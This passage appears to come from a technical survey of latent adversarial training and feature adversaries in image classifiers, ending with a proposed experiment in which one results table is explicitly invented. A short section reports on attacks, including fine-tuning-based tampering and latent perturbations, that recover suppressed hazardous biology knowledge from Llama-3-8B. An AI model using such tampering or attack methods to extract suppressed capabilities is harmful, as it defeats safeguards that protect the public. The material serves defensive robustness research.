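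The budget $\rho$ is measured in units of activation, so it has the same scale problem as the layer scores in CLAT and SAFER. If training made every activation at the chosen layer ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, a latent perturbation of fixed size would have a tenth of its former effect. A network could therefore become more resistant to latent perturbations of a fixed size without becoming any more robust to perturbed images.

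One way to prevent this is to set the budget in proportion to the activations or to the shifts that an attack causes in them. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes latent adversarial training of a language model with a fixed $\ell_2$-norm limit of 6.

### Hidden layers of a robust network

Kumari and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that resists PGD on the image also resists perturbations of its hidden layers. They used networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. For each layer $i$ that they sampled, they ran PGD on the test images and set the latent budget from the largest change in any activation, averaged over the images:

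$$\rho_i \propto \mathrm{mean}_x \, \|\phi_i(x+\delta) - \phi_i(x)\|_\infty$$

They then ran PGD on that layer's activations. On every dataset, accuracy was lower than when PGD perturbed the image. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last layers. They published these results only as graphs. They concluded that the hidden layers of robust networks are highly vulnerable to small perturbations.

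This result is almost inevitable because the latent attack's budget is the largest change PGD causes in any one activation. Suppose PGD on an image changes four activations by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0. A latent attack with a budget of 1.0 can raise or lower each of the four by up to 1.0, so it can reproduce PGD's effect on the layer or perturb the layer far more.

### Why the two budgets do not match

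An allowed change to the image can produce only certain representations:

$$\Phi_\epsilon(x) = \{\phi(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

A latent attack searches a different set, the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\phi(x)$. Either set can contain points that the other lacks.

A network with one input value and two activations is enough to show this. Let $\phi(x) = (x, 4x)$, let the input be 0.5 and let the input budget be 0.1. The original representation is $(0.5, 2)$, and the allowed inputs produce only the points on the line from $(0.4, 1.6)$ to $(0.6, 2.4)$. A latent budget of 0.2 in the max norm allows the square in which $r_1$ runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and $r_2$ from 1.8 to 2.2. Now consider two possible versions of the later layers:

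- **Latent failure without an input failure.** The network is correct when $4r_1 - r_2 < 0.5$. For any input at all, $4r_1 - r_2$ is exactly 0, so no change to the input causes an error. But the latent attack can reach $(0.7, 1.8)$, where the value is 1 and the network is wrong.
- **Input failure without a latent failure.** The network is correct when $r_2 > 1.7$. No point in the square has $r_2$ below 1.8, so every latent attack fails. But changing the input to 0.4 gives $r_2 = 1.6$, and the network is wrong.

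A latent budget of 0.4 would cover every representation that an allowed input can produce. If the later layers classified every point in that larger square correctly, the network would be robust at the input. For a real network, a proof of this kind needs a guaranteed limit on how far the representation can move, and a guarantee that no latent perturbation within that limit causes an error. PGD provides neither, because it may miss larger shifts and perturbations that cause errors. Kumari and colleagues' budget is also based on an average, so the representations of some images move further than it allows.

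The mismatch is larger in language models, whose inputs are made of discrete tokens (words or parts of words). The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and most vectors correspond to no token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that replacing adversarial embeddings with the nearest real tokens consistently stopped the attack from working. Another token sequence might still have had the same effect, so this does not prove that the models were robust to text attacks.

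### The Latent Attack

Kumari and colleagues also built an attack that tries to turn latent failures into input failures. It alternates between two stages:

1. Run PGD on the activations of a chosen layer to find a nearby representation with a higher loss.
2. Change the image, within the input budget, so that its representation moves towards the one from stage 1.

The second stage is a feature adversary which, like LOTS, can target a representation that belongs to no real image. The table shows the remaining accuracy for the layer that worked best on each dataset.

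| Dataset | PGD on the image | Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.52 (100 steps) | 90.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.41 (10 steps) | 47.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.01 (10 steps) | 22.87 |

The attack beat PGD by 1.7 points on MNIST and practically matched it on the other two datasets. Accuracy should have fallen much further if most of the latent failures had corresponded to allowed images and stage 2 had found those images. The attack also worked best at the first or second layer sampled, although deeper layers had generally looked more vulnerable. Many of the latent failures in deeper layers probably could not be produced by any allowed image, though stage 2 may also have missed some that could.

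### Fine-tuning on latent perturbations

Training against a latent perturbation may help even if no image can produce it. Kumari and colleagues argue that making the later layers less sensitive also limits how much the whole network can amplify a change to its input.

Their method starts from an adversarially trained network. For each batch, they run PGD once on the images and once on the activations of one hidden layer, with the latent budget recomputed for that batch. They then update the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses. On CIFAR-10 the latent loss had 80% of the weight. Fine-tuning took between one and five epochs, depending on the dataset. These are the accuracies under 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the rest:

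| Dataset | More adversarial training | Random noise in the hidden layer | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 46.41 | 53.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 21.86 | 26.41 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52 | 53.96 | 59.97 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04 | 17.32 | 20.11 |
| MNIST | 92.92 | 92.16 | 93.31 |

Accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images rose slightly, from 87.27% to 87.80%, but on Restricted ImageNet it fell by about two points. Random noise had little effect, so the gains came from adversarial perturbations. A single-step latent attack was not enough either, and left CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD at 48.83%. The choice of layer mattered less, since picking one of four layers at random for each update gave 53.50%, close to the best result from a single layer.

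Croce and Hein later tested the CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, a much stronger output-loss attack than PGD, and measured 49.12% accuracy, about four points below the published figure. The same attack reduced Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.04%. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy on unchanged images, so latent fine-tuning seems to have added about 5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 6.9 under PGD.

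### Sufficient Adversarial Training

Jin and colleagues defend against attacks such as LAFEAT with a method they call Sufficient Adversarial Training. It perturbs the image, but both the attack and the training loss involve hidden layers.

LAFEAT had caused errors with smaller shifts in the hidden layers than PGD, so the training attack looks for a high output loss with small shifts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta), y) - \frac{\Lambda}{n} \sum_{l=1}^{n} \|\phi_l(x+\delta) - \phi_l(x)\|_2$$

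The sum covers $n$ layers in the last residual block. The weight $\Lambda$ is a random number between zero and a chosen maximum, so some perturbations resemble ordinary PGD examples and others move the hidden layers less. CLAT instead searches for perturbations that move the hidden layers as much as possible.

The training loss then adds a penalty for each representation's distance from the average for its class, or centroid, $\mu_{l,y}$:

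$$L(f(x+\delta), y) + \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_{l=1}^{n} \|\phi_l(x+\delta) - \mu_{l,y}\|$$

This is a simplified form of the penalty, which Jin and colleagues average over the classes. They estimate the centroids from the current batch. The penalty pulls images of the same class together, which should leave an attacker less room to move them.

The method can be combined with other kinds of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without it and with it:

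| Network | Combined with | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 38.75 → 42.92 | 38.02 → 42.52 | 37.05 → 43.08 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 44.88 → 45.80 | 43.38 → 43.69 | 42.02 → 45.35 |
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 47.07 → 48.82 | 47.36 → 47.64 | 46.14 → 48.95 |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 44.72 → 44.95 | 44.24 → 44.10 | 41.71 → 43.75 |
| Wide ResNet | TRADES | 49.92 → 50.40 | 47.57 → 48.28 | 45.31 → 49.35 |
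| Wide ResNet | AWP | 54.36 → 54.60 | 50.14 → 51.44 | 48.61 → 54.70 |

Measured with LAFEAT alone, the gains range from 2.0 to 6.1 points. LAFEAT was the strongest attack on all six original networks but weaker than AutoAttack on five of the six new ones, so it is fairer to compare the lowest accuracy under any attack before and after the new training. By that measure, the gains are between 1.5 and 5.5 points. On the last network in the table, LAFEAT did slightly worse than plain PGD. The new training may have made LAFEAT's auxiliary classifiers less useful for guiding the attack.

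Running the attacks for 1,000 steps lowered the ResNet-18's worst result only from 42.52% to 42.06%. On the Wide ResNet, however, LAFEAT left 44.55% of images correctly classified after 1,000 steps and 43.75% after 100. A longer attack should not do worse, so LAFEAT's settings probably did not suit these networks.

The benefit also shrank with more training data. Jin and colleagues used no data augmentation in their main experiments, but in another test they added generated images to TRADES training. Their method gained 2.5 points with 100,000 extra images, 1.1 with 500,000 and 0.7 with a million, measured by the lowest result from AutoAttack or LAFEAT.

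### The Robustness Feature Adapter

An adapter is a small module inserted into an existing network. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) train one on latent perturbations. They usually perturb the third stage of the network, with a step size proportional to the average activation, and insert the adapter at the fourth. During training, the adapter learns to separate features that survive the perturbation from those that do not. At test time, it passes only the robust features to the later layers.

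The original network (the backbone) can stay frozen or train along with the adapter. With a frozen backbone, a batch took 0.44 seconds, compared with 1.86 seconds for ordinary adversarial training.

Wu and colleagues tested the result with PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, for up to 100 steps. These are the white-box results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a frozen backbone:

| Backbone | Adapter | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
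|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | No | 95.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean-trained | Yes | 93.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarially trained | No | 85.7 | 56.0 | 48.4 |
| Adversarially trained | Yes | 84.1 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| The same, with generated images | No | 92.9 | 74.7 | 67.9 |
| The same, with generated images | Yes | 92.1 | 73.7 | 72.2 |

Adding an adapter to a clean-trained backbone gave almost no robustness. Wu and colleagues also report 92.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for this combination, but in that test the attacker knew the backbone and not the adapter, so the attack targeted a different network from the one being tested. In the same gray-box setting, another version scored 97.9% under PGD, higher than its 94.3% on unchanged images. These results are weak evidence about the worst case within the perturbation budget.

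On the two robust backbones, the adapter raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.2 and 4.3 points but lowered it slightly under PGD. The adapter may have corrected some errors that only AutoAttack finds, or it may have made AutoAttack less effective. The $\ell_2$ results give some reason to suspect the second. Adding the adapter to the standard adversarially trained network raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 7.5% to 53.8%, while accuracy under PGD went from 32.5% to 32.0%. The adapter thus seems to have interfered with the Carlini–Wagner attack without making the network more robust to PGD.

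Wu and colleagues do not report any attack whose objective is defined on a hidden layer. For an adapter trained on perturbations of one layer, a feature adversary targeting that layer would test whether the adapter's resistance carries over to perturbed images. Feature adversaries targeting other layers would test whether the resistance is specific to the layer used in training.

### Latent training in language models

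Latent perturbations appeal to developers of language models, who cannot use gradients to make small changes to text. Che, Casper and colleagues compared attacks on the text with attacks inside the model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology, then tried to recover that knowledge.

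One method, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. Che and colleagues tested it with and without latent adversarial training, updating only layers 5 to 7 in both cases. The scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, so lower is better.

| Model | No attack | Best input-level attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
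| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |

Latent adversarial training did not help here. The best input-level attack recovered 7 points instead of 8, but the model started 6 points higher. The last column covers tampering attacks, which include fine-tuning and other weight changes as well as latent perturbations, so it does not show the effect of latent perturbations alone.

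Among the 65 models trained to suppress this knowledge, those more vulnerable to latent attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to input-level attacks. The relationship was weaker for a separate set of attacks by the UK AI Security Institute. Among nine models tested on refusing harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between vulnerability to tampering and vulnerability to input-level attacks, which they attributed to the small number of models. A successful latent attack on a language model is therefore a good reason to search harder for text that causes the same failure.

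## Do feature adversaries lower the measured robustness of partly trained networks?

The argument that feature adversaries would lower a partly trained network's measured robustness has four premises:

1. The frozen layers are still as sensitive to small input changes as clean training made them.
2. An allowed change to an image can therefore give it the same representation as an image from another class.
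3. The retrained layers cannot tell the two images apart.
4. The attacks that researchers have already run did not find these changes.

If all four premises are true, a feature adversary can fool the network on images where every earlier attack failed. No published experiment appears to test this directly, so each premise has to be judged on proofs and indirect evidence.

### Exact collisions

Suppose $x$ and $x'$ belong to different classes, and an allowed change $\delta$ gives $\phi(x+\delta) = \phi(x')$. Then, for any later layers $g$:

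1. $g$ receives the same input for $x+\delta$ and $x'$, so the network makes the same prediction for both.
2. The two images have different correct classes, so the prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

If the network classifies $x'$ correctly, it must misclassify $x+\delta$. This holds for any $g$, so adversarially training the later layers cannot prevent the error. Similarly, if both images are perturbed so that $\phi(x+\delta) = \phi(x'+\delta')$, the network can be robust on at most one of the two images.

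In the toy network with $h = x_1 + 10x_2$, the input $A = (0.5, 0.05)$ belongs to the first class and $B = (-0.5, -0.05)$ to the second. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.1 can move $h$ anywhere from −0.1 to 2.1 for $A$, and from −2.1 to 0.1 for $B$. These ranges overlap, so the attacker can, for example, change $A$ to $(0.4, -0.04)$ or $B$ to $(-0.4, 0.04)$, both of which give $h = 0$. Later layers could protect $A$ by predicting the first class whenever $h$ is at least −0.1, but the attacker could then fool the network on $B$.

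Retraining the first layer to $h = x_1 + 2x_2$ solves the problem. $h$ then ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 for $A$ and from −0.9 to −0.3 for $B$, so a network that uses the sign of $h$ classifies both correctly.

In the original toy network, $A$ cannot reach $B$'s unchanged value of $h = -1$, so an attack that changes only $A$ cannot produce an exact match, even though a collision exists. A search for collisions has to change both images.

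*Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* (2022) traces a line of work from Sabour and colleagues to adversarial examples whose predictions are identical, or almost identical, to those for another image in the dataset. Matching predictions means that one particular network confuses the two images, whereas a collision at $\phi$ affects every network built on the same early layers.

### How many errors a collision adds

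A collision does not always lower measured robust accuracy, because an earlier attack may already have fooled the network on one of the two images. If 10,000 test images form 5,000 separate colliding pairs, true robust accuracy is at most 50%. But if earlier attacks had already reduced measured accuracy to 43%, the collisions might reveal no new errors.

A collision guarantees a new error if both images survived the earlier attacks. When only $x$ changes, it is enough that $x$ survived and that the network classifies the unchanged $x'$ correctly.

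Several collisions can also involve the same image. If one image collides with three others, a classifier can misclassify that image and still classify the other three correctly under attack, so three collisions force only one error. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, account for this using a conflict graph, with a point for each image and a line between any two images of different classes that can collide. For two classes, they prove which combinations of correct predictions the best later layers can achieve. A search that misses some collisions still gives a valid but weaker limit.

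### Collisions in real networks

Bhagoji and colleagues measure how easily two images collide by the smallest budget that lets them collide. With no layers, this budget is half the distance between the images, so for $A$ and $B$ under the max norm it is 0.5. It is about 0.09 after the toy network's original first layer and 0.2 after the retrained one.

ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, can also cause collisions. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can move each of the points $(1, 4)$ and $(9, -5)$ by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 5. The attacker moves them to $(4, 0)$ and $(4, -5)$, and ReLU maps both to $(4, 0)$. Without ReLU, the attacker would need a budget of about 6.02 per point to make them identical.

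They applied the method to pairs of classes from MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. For small fully connected networks, they calculated the lowest loss that any later layers could achieve under attack. Fixing the first linear layer already raised this minimum, and including the first ReLU raised it considerably more. Layers from adversarially trained networks generally allowed a lower loss than layers from clean-trained networks. These results support the first two premises for these networks, although the $\ell_2$ budgets of 2 to 6 are not comparable with 8/255.

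In the same study, however, a first convolutional layer did not raise the minimum loss, because it produced far more activations than the image has values. For example, a common version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 3,072 input values into 65,536 activations in its first layer, which is more than enough to give every image its own representation.

Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that the collision method treats any layer of this kind as perfectly robust, since later layers could in principle undo a bad choice of representation. The method therefore gives no information about most layers of a convolutional network. Wang and Cullina add a random linear projection to a smaller space and look for collisions there. This gives information about the representation, but a collision after the projection does not mean that every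 possible $g$ fails, because $g$ can use the details that the projection removed.

### Near matches

If two representations are close but not identical, some function can always separate them. It may have to be very steep, however. Suppose no logit of $g$ can change by more than $L$ times the change in the representation, and the two representations are a distance $d$ apart. The gap between two logits can then change by at most $2Ld$. To get both images right with a margin of $m$, the gap has to go from $m$ in favour of one class to $m$ in favour of the other, a change of $2m$. Therefore

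$$m \le Ld$$

With $L = 100$ and $d = 0.01$, the network can classify both images correctly, but its margin on at least one of them is at most 1. Because a small margin is not an error, the third premise requires a limit on how steep the retrained layers are, and such limits are usually too loose for deep networks.

Another approach is to ask how much information about the input survives in the representation. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, use mutual information, which measures how well one quantity can be predicted from another. Let $I_{\min}$ be the lowest mutual information between inputs and representations that an attacker can cause within the budget. If there are $K$ equally common classes, they prove that every later classifier has an error rate under attack of at least

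$$1 - \frac{I_{\min} + \log 2}{\log K}$$

With ten classes, natural logarithms and $I_{\min} = 1$, no later classifier can have an error rate below about 26%. If $I_{\min}$ is above 1.61, the formula gives a negative number, which places no limit on the error rate.

This bound does not require an exact collision between particular images, but it does not solve the problem of near matches, because no information is lost if every input has its own representation, however close together the classes are. For real networks, Zhu and colleagues also had to estimate the mutual information from samples. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with more robust representations were themselves more robust, which supports the link but does not prove it for any one network.

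### Sensitivity of the frozen layers

A layer with frozen weights still responds the same way to a given input, but whether it remains a weak point depends on the layers before it. If those are frozen too, the same image perturbation will affect the layer as it did before, unless the batch normalisation averages have changed. If the earlier layers have been adversarially trained, they may shrink the perturbation before it reaches the frozen layer.

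One experiment suggests that clean training causes much of the sensitivity. Siddiqui and Breuel reset individual layers of a clean-trained ResNet-50 without retraining them. Resetting an early layer tended to make the network substantially more robust to their attack, but it usually also damaged ordinary accuracy and may have given the attack worse gradients. Sabour and colleagues found that feature adversaries also worked on networks with random weights, so some of the sensitivity probably comes from the architecture.

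The first premise is therefore most plausible when the network's first layers are clean-trained and then frozen. How much a feature adversary could add depends on which layers were adversarially trained.

### Frozen early layers

The argument best fits networks with frozen early layers, but many of them already have little measured robustness. With nine frozen layers, Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet was only 17.45% accurate under PGD. If PGD leaves 0.2% of images correctly classified, another attack can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

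The exception is the ResNet with five frozen layers, which had an accuracy of 43.10% under 100 steps of PGD. It has clean early layers and enough remaining accuracy for a meaningful test. But AutoAttack alone would probably lower this accuracy, as it does for most networks, so comparing a feature adversary only with PGD would exaggerate the feature adversary's contribution.

### Frozen late layers

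When the early layers are adversarially trained and the late ones are not, the weakness can lie entirely in $g$. *Feature Purification* separates the effects of the early and late layers in an experiment on a ResNet-34. The researchers froze the layers before a chosen point at robust weights, reset the later layers to random weights and trained them on clean images, which gave 0% accuracy under attack. They then trained the same later layers adversarially until the network was as robust as the original.

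The drop to 0% in *Feature Purification* (2020) occurred because the clean-trained later layers were too sensitive to the small differences that remained in the early layers' output. Collisions in that output cannot explain the drop, since the early layers were the same in both cases. Shafahi and colleagues found that robustness survives when only the last few blocks are retrained on clean images, so the result may depend on how many layers are retrained and for how long.

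A feature adversary that matches a guide at the end of the robust layers is poorly suited to exploiting this weakness. Those layers limit how far the representation can move, and the later layers determine which small movements affect the output. The gradient of an output-loss attack reflects this because it passes through $g$. A feature adversary would need an objective at a layer inside $g$ to have a better chance.

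Bakiskan and colleagues' network with 13 retrained early layers and clean, frozen late layers is another good candidate for a test. It scored 45.81% under PGD.

### Batch normalisation and selected weights

Batch normalisation training and SAFT both start from clean-trained networks and freeze most of the weights. The resulting networks have moderate accuracy under AutoAttack (29.5% for a ResNet-20 and 41.61% for a ViT-B). A new attack could lower their measured accuracy more than that of most networks with frozen early layers.

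The argument is harder to apply to them because frozen and trained parameters are mixed throughout the network. In the ResNet-20, only the first convolution comes before any trained parameter. In its standard form, this layer maps 3,072 input values to 16,384 activations, so exact collisions are unlikely. After that, every set of frozen filters is followed by a trained scale and shift, which can scale down the channels that an attack exploits.

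SAFT is similar. Wang and colleagues cut each CIFAR-10 image into 4-by-4-pixel patches of 48 values each, and the ViT-B's first layer turns each patch into 768 activations. SAFT freezes this layer, but a linear layer of that shape preserves all the information in the patch unless its weights are badly degenerate. SAFT trains weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices that follow.

This rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which a frozen layer makes two classes identical before any trained parameter is applied, but frozen weights deeper in the network could still amplify a perturbation.

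There is also some evidence that extreme logits do not mask the batch normalisation network's errors. Walter and colleagues found that the distribution of its logits, on both clean and adversarial images, came to resemble that of the fully adversarially trained network. However, output-loss attacks can also fail for reasons other than extreme logits.

Gopal and colleagues applied CLAT to six clean-trained networks, which are also candidates. They usually apply it after adversarial training, in which case the frozen layers are not clean-trained and the first premise does not hold. The six networks' accuracy under attack ranged from 32.67% for a VGG-19 to 42.1% for a large Wide ResNet, and their ordinary accuracy from 75.05% to 83.35%. They do not specify the attack used. CLAT trains against shifts in hidden layers, so these networks may be better protected against feature adversaries than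 those trained with SAFT.

### What the existing attacks may have missed

The fourth premise is the hardest to support. An output-loss attack computes its gradient through the frozen layers as well as the trained ones. If a frozen layer amplifies a perturbation in a harmful direction, it also tends to increase the gradient in that direction, which makes the weakness easier to find. A feature adversary has an advantage only if something in the later layers makes the gradient misleading.

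The workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* suggests that output-loss attacks may not fully test the earlier layers. In experiments with a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, attacks changed the final prediction, but the early and middle representations still mostly indicated the original class. Siddiqui and Breuel could tell clean and adversarial representations apart even in early layers, but the two findings are compatible because a representation can be unusual and still be closest to the right class.

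The same experiments also give a reason to doubt that feature adversaries would do better. Attacks designed to fool a particular middle layer had only a limited effect on what other layers indicated, so a feature adversary could succeed at its chosen layer without changing the network's prediction.

Researchers have tested some partly trained networks with several output-loss attacks. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for a DenseNet-121 trained with CLAT after ordinary adversarial training and for the ViT-B trained with SAFT. The budget was 0.03 for CLAT and 8/255 for SAFT.

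| Attack | DenseNet-121, CLAT | ViT-B, SAFT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps (CLAT) or 20 steps (SAFT) | 60.60 | 44.41 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 58.52 | 44.04 |
| AutoAttack, including targeted attacks | 49.91 | 41.61 |
| Feature adversary | not reported | not reported |

Running PGD for longer lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for CLAT and 0.4 for SAFT. AutoAttack, which uses no hidden-layer objective, lowered it by another 8.6 points for CLAT and 2.4 for SAFT. The fourth premise is partly right, since PGD missed many errors, but better output-loss attacks found them. Whether a feature adversary would find more has not been tested.

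### The closest measurements

The most direct comparisons of feature adversaries with output-loss attacks use fully trained networks. Addepalli and colleagues tested four kinds of feature adversary on a network with noise in its last hidden representation, and all four were weaker than PGD. The network correctly classified 58.6% of images under a fifth, which was also designed to reduce the noise, compared with 53.3% under PGD.

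Removing the training penalty on differences between clean and adversarial representations lowered that network's accuracy under six output-loss attacks from 50.64% to 40.60%, measured without the noise. Addepalli and colleagues report feature attacks only for the version with the penalty. Testing these attacks on the version without it, which is closer to a partly trained network, would have shown whether they do better when representations lack this protection.

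LAFEAT beat AutoAttack by small margins on networks whose layers had all been trained with the defence. Yu and colleagues conclude that robustness may depend on how well an attacker uses hidden components and should no longer be viewed as a property of the network as a whole. Their results are a good reason to test partly trained networks with LAFEAT too, but they don't show what those tests would find. Clean frozen layers could make hidden-layer objectives more useful, or they could make the output loss easier to exploit.

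### A decisive test

A test would need at least three partly trained networks: one with a few clean early layers frozen, one with only batch normalisation trained, and one trained with SAFT. Each would need a fully adversarially trained control with the same design, starting weights, data and training attack. Training each network several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

The test could then proceed as follows:

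1. **Run strong ordinary attacks.** Use AutoAttack and 1,000 steps of PGD with several restarts. Keep only the images that survive all of them.
2. **Run a feature adversary on the survivors.** Set objectives at the last frozen layer and the first trained layer. For each of the nine wrong classes, use five guide images that the network classifies correctly. With 100 steps per attempt, this takes $2 \times 9 \times 5 \times 100 = 9{,}000$ gradient steps per image.
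3. **Give an output-loss attack the same budget.** Aim a margin loss at each of the nine wrong classes, with ten random restarts of 100 steps. This also takes 9,000 gradient steps.
4. **Check every success.** Run the changed image through the whole network and confirm that the prediction is wrong and the change is within the budget.
5. **Record results for each image.** Count which images only the feature adversary fooled, which only the output-loss attack fooled and which both fooled.

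Both attacks should use the same optimiser and step-size rule. The researcher should choose guides and settings on separate images, since trying many options on the test images would give the feature adversary extra attempts. A feature adversary's gradient steps take less compute because they skip the later layers, so running time is worth reporting.

When frozen and trained weights are mixed, as in SAFT, no single boundary separates them. The test should then include several layers at different depths and use fewer guides to keep the total at 9,000 steps.

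The next table shows what the results might look like for one partly trained network and its control. The numbers are invented and refer to 10,000 test images.

| Result | Partly trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Survived the ordinary attacks | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Fooled by the extra output-loss attack | 20 | 20 |
| Fooled by the feature adversary | 100 | 30 |
| Feature adversary's lead | 80 | 10 |

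The feature adversary lowers the partly trained network's measured accuracy from 30% to 29%, a difference of 100 errors. Twenty of these could be due to extra computation alone, because the output-loss attack also found 20 more errors when given the same number of steps. That leaves 80 errors that the feature adversary found beyond the output-loss attack's total. On the control, it found only 10 more than the output-loss attack, so 70 of the 80 look specific to partial training.

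A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If both attacks fooled 5 of the partly trained network's images, only the feature adversary fooled another 95 and only the output-loss attack fooled another 15. The feature adversary's lead of 80 images then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{95 + 15} \approx 10.5$ images. This standard error reflects only the choice of test images, not differences between training runs.

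If the feature adversary instead led by 80 images on both networks, it would be a better search method in general, and partial training would not be the reason for its lead. If the two attacks succeeded on equally many images on each network, the hidden-layer objective would have added nothing beyond extra attempts. The two networks have different numbers of survivors, so a second control with about the same measured accuracy as the partly trained network would make the comparison fairer.

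Even if the lead is larger on the partly trained network, the clean frozen layers may not be the cause. A researcher could test this by replacing them with frozen layers from an adversarially trained network and retraining the rest in the same way. For batch normalisation training, this means starting from adversarially trained filters. If the lead disappears, the clean layers were probably responsible, but if it remains, the cause is more likely to be how the trained parameters affect the gradient. Repeating the output-loss attack with rescaled logits or more precise arithmetic would help to identify a gradient problem.

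If the feature adversary found nothing new, that would be evidence against the argument, but collisions could still exist. Bhagoji and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to look for collisions, and even on small networks it found far fewer than their own algorithm did. Their algorithm searches the linear regions of a ReLU network one at a time, and it would have to be much faster to work on the deep networks used for ImageNet.
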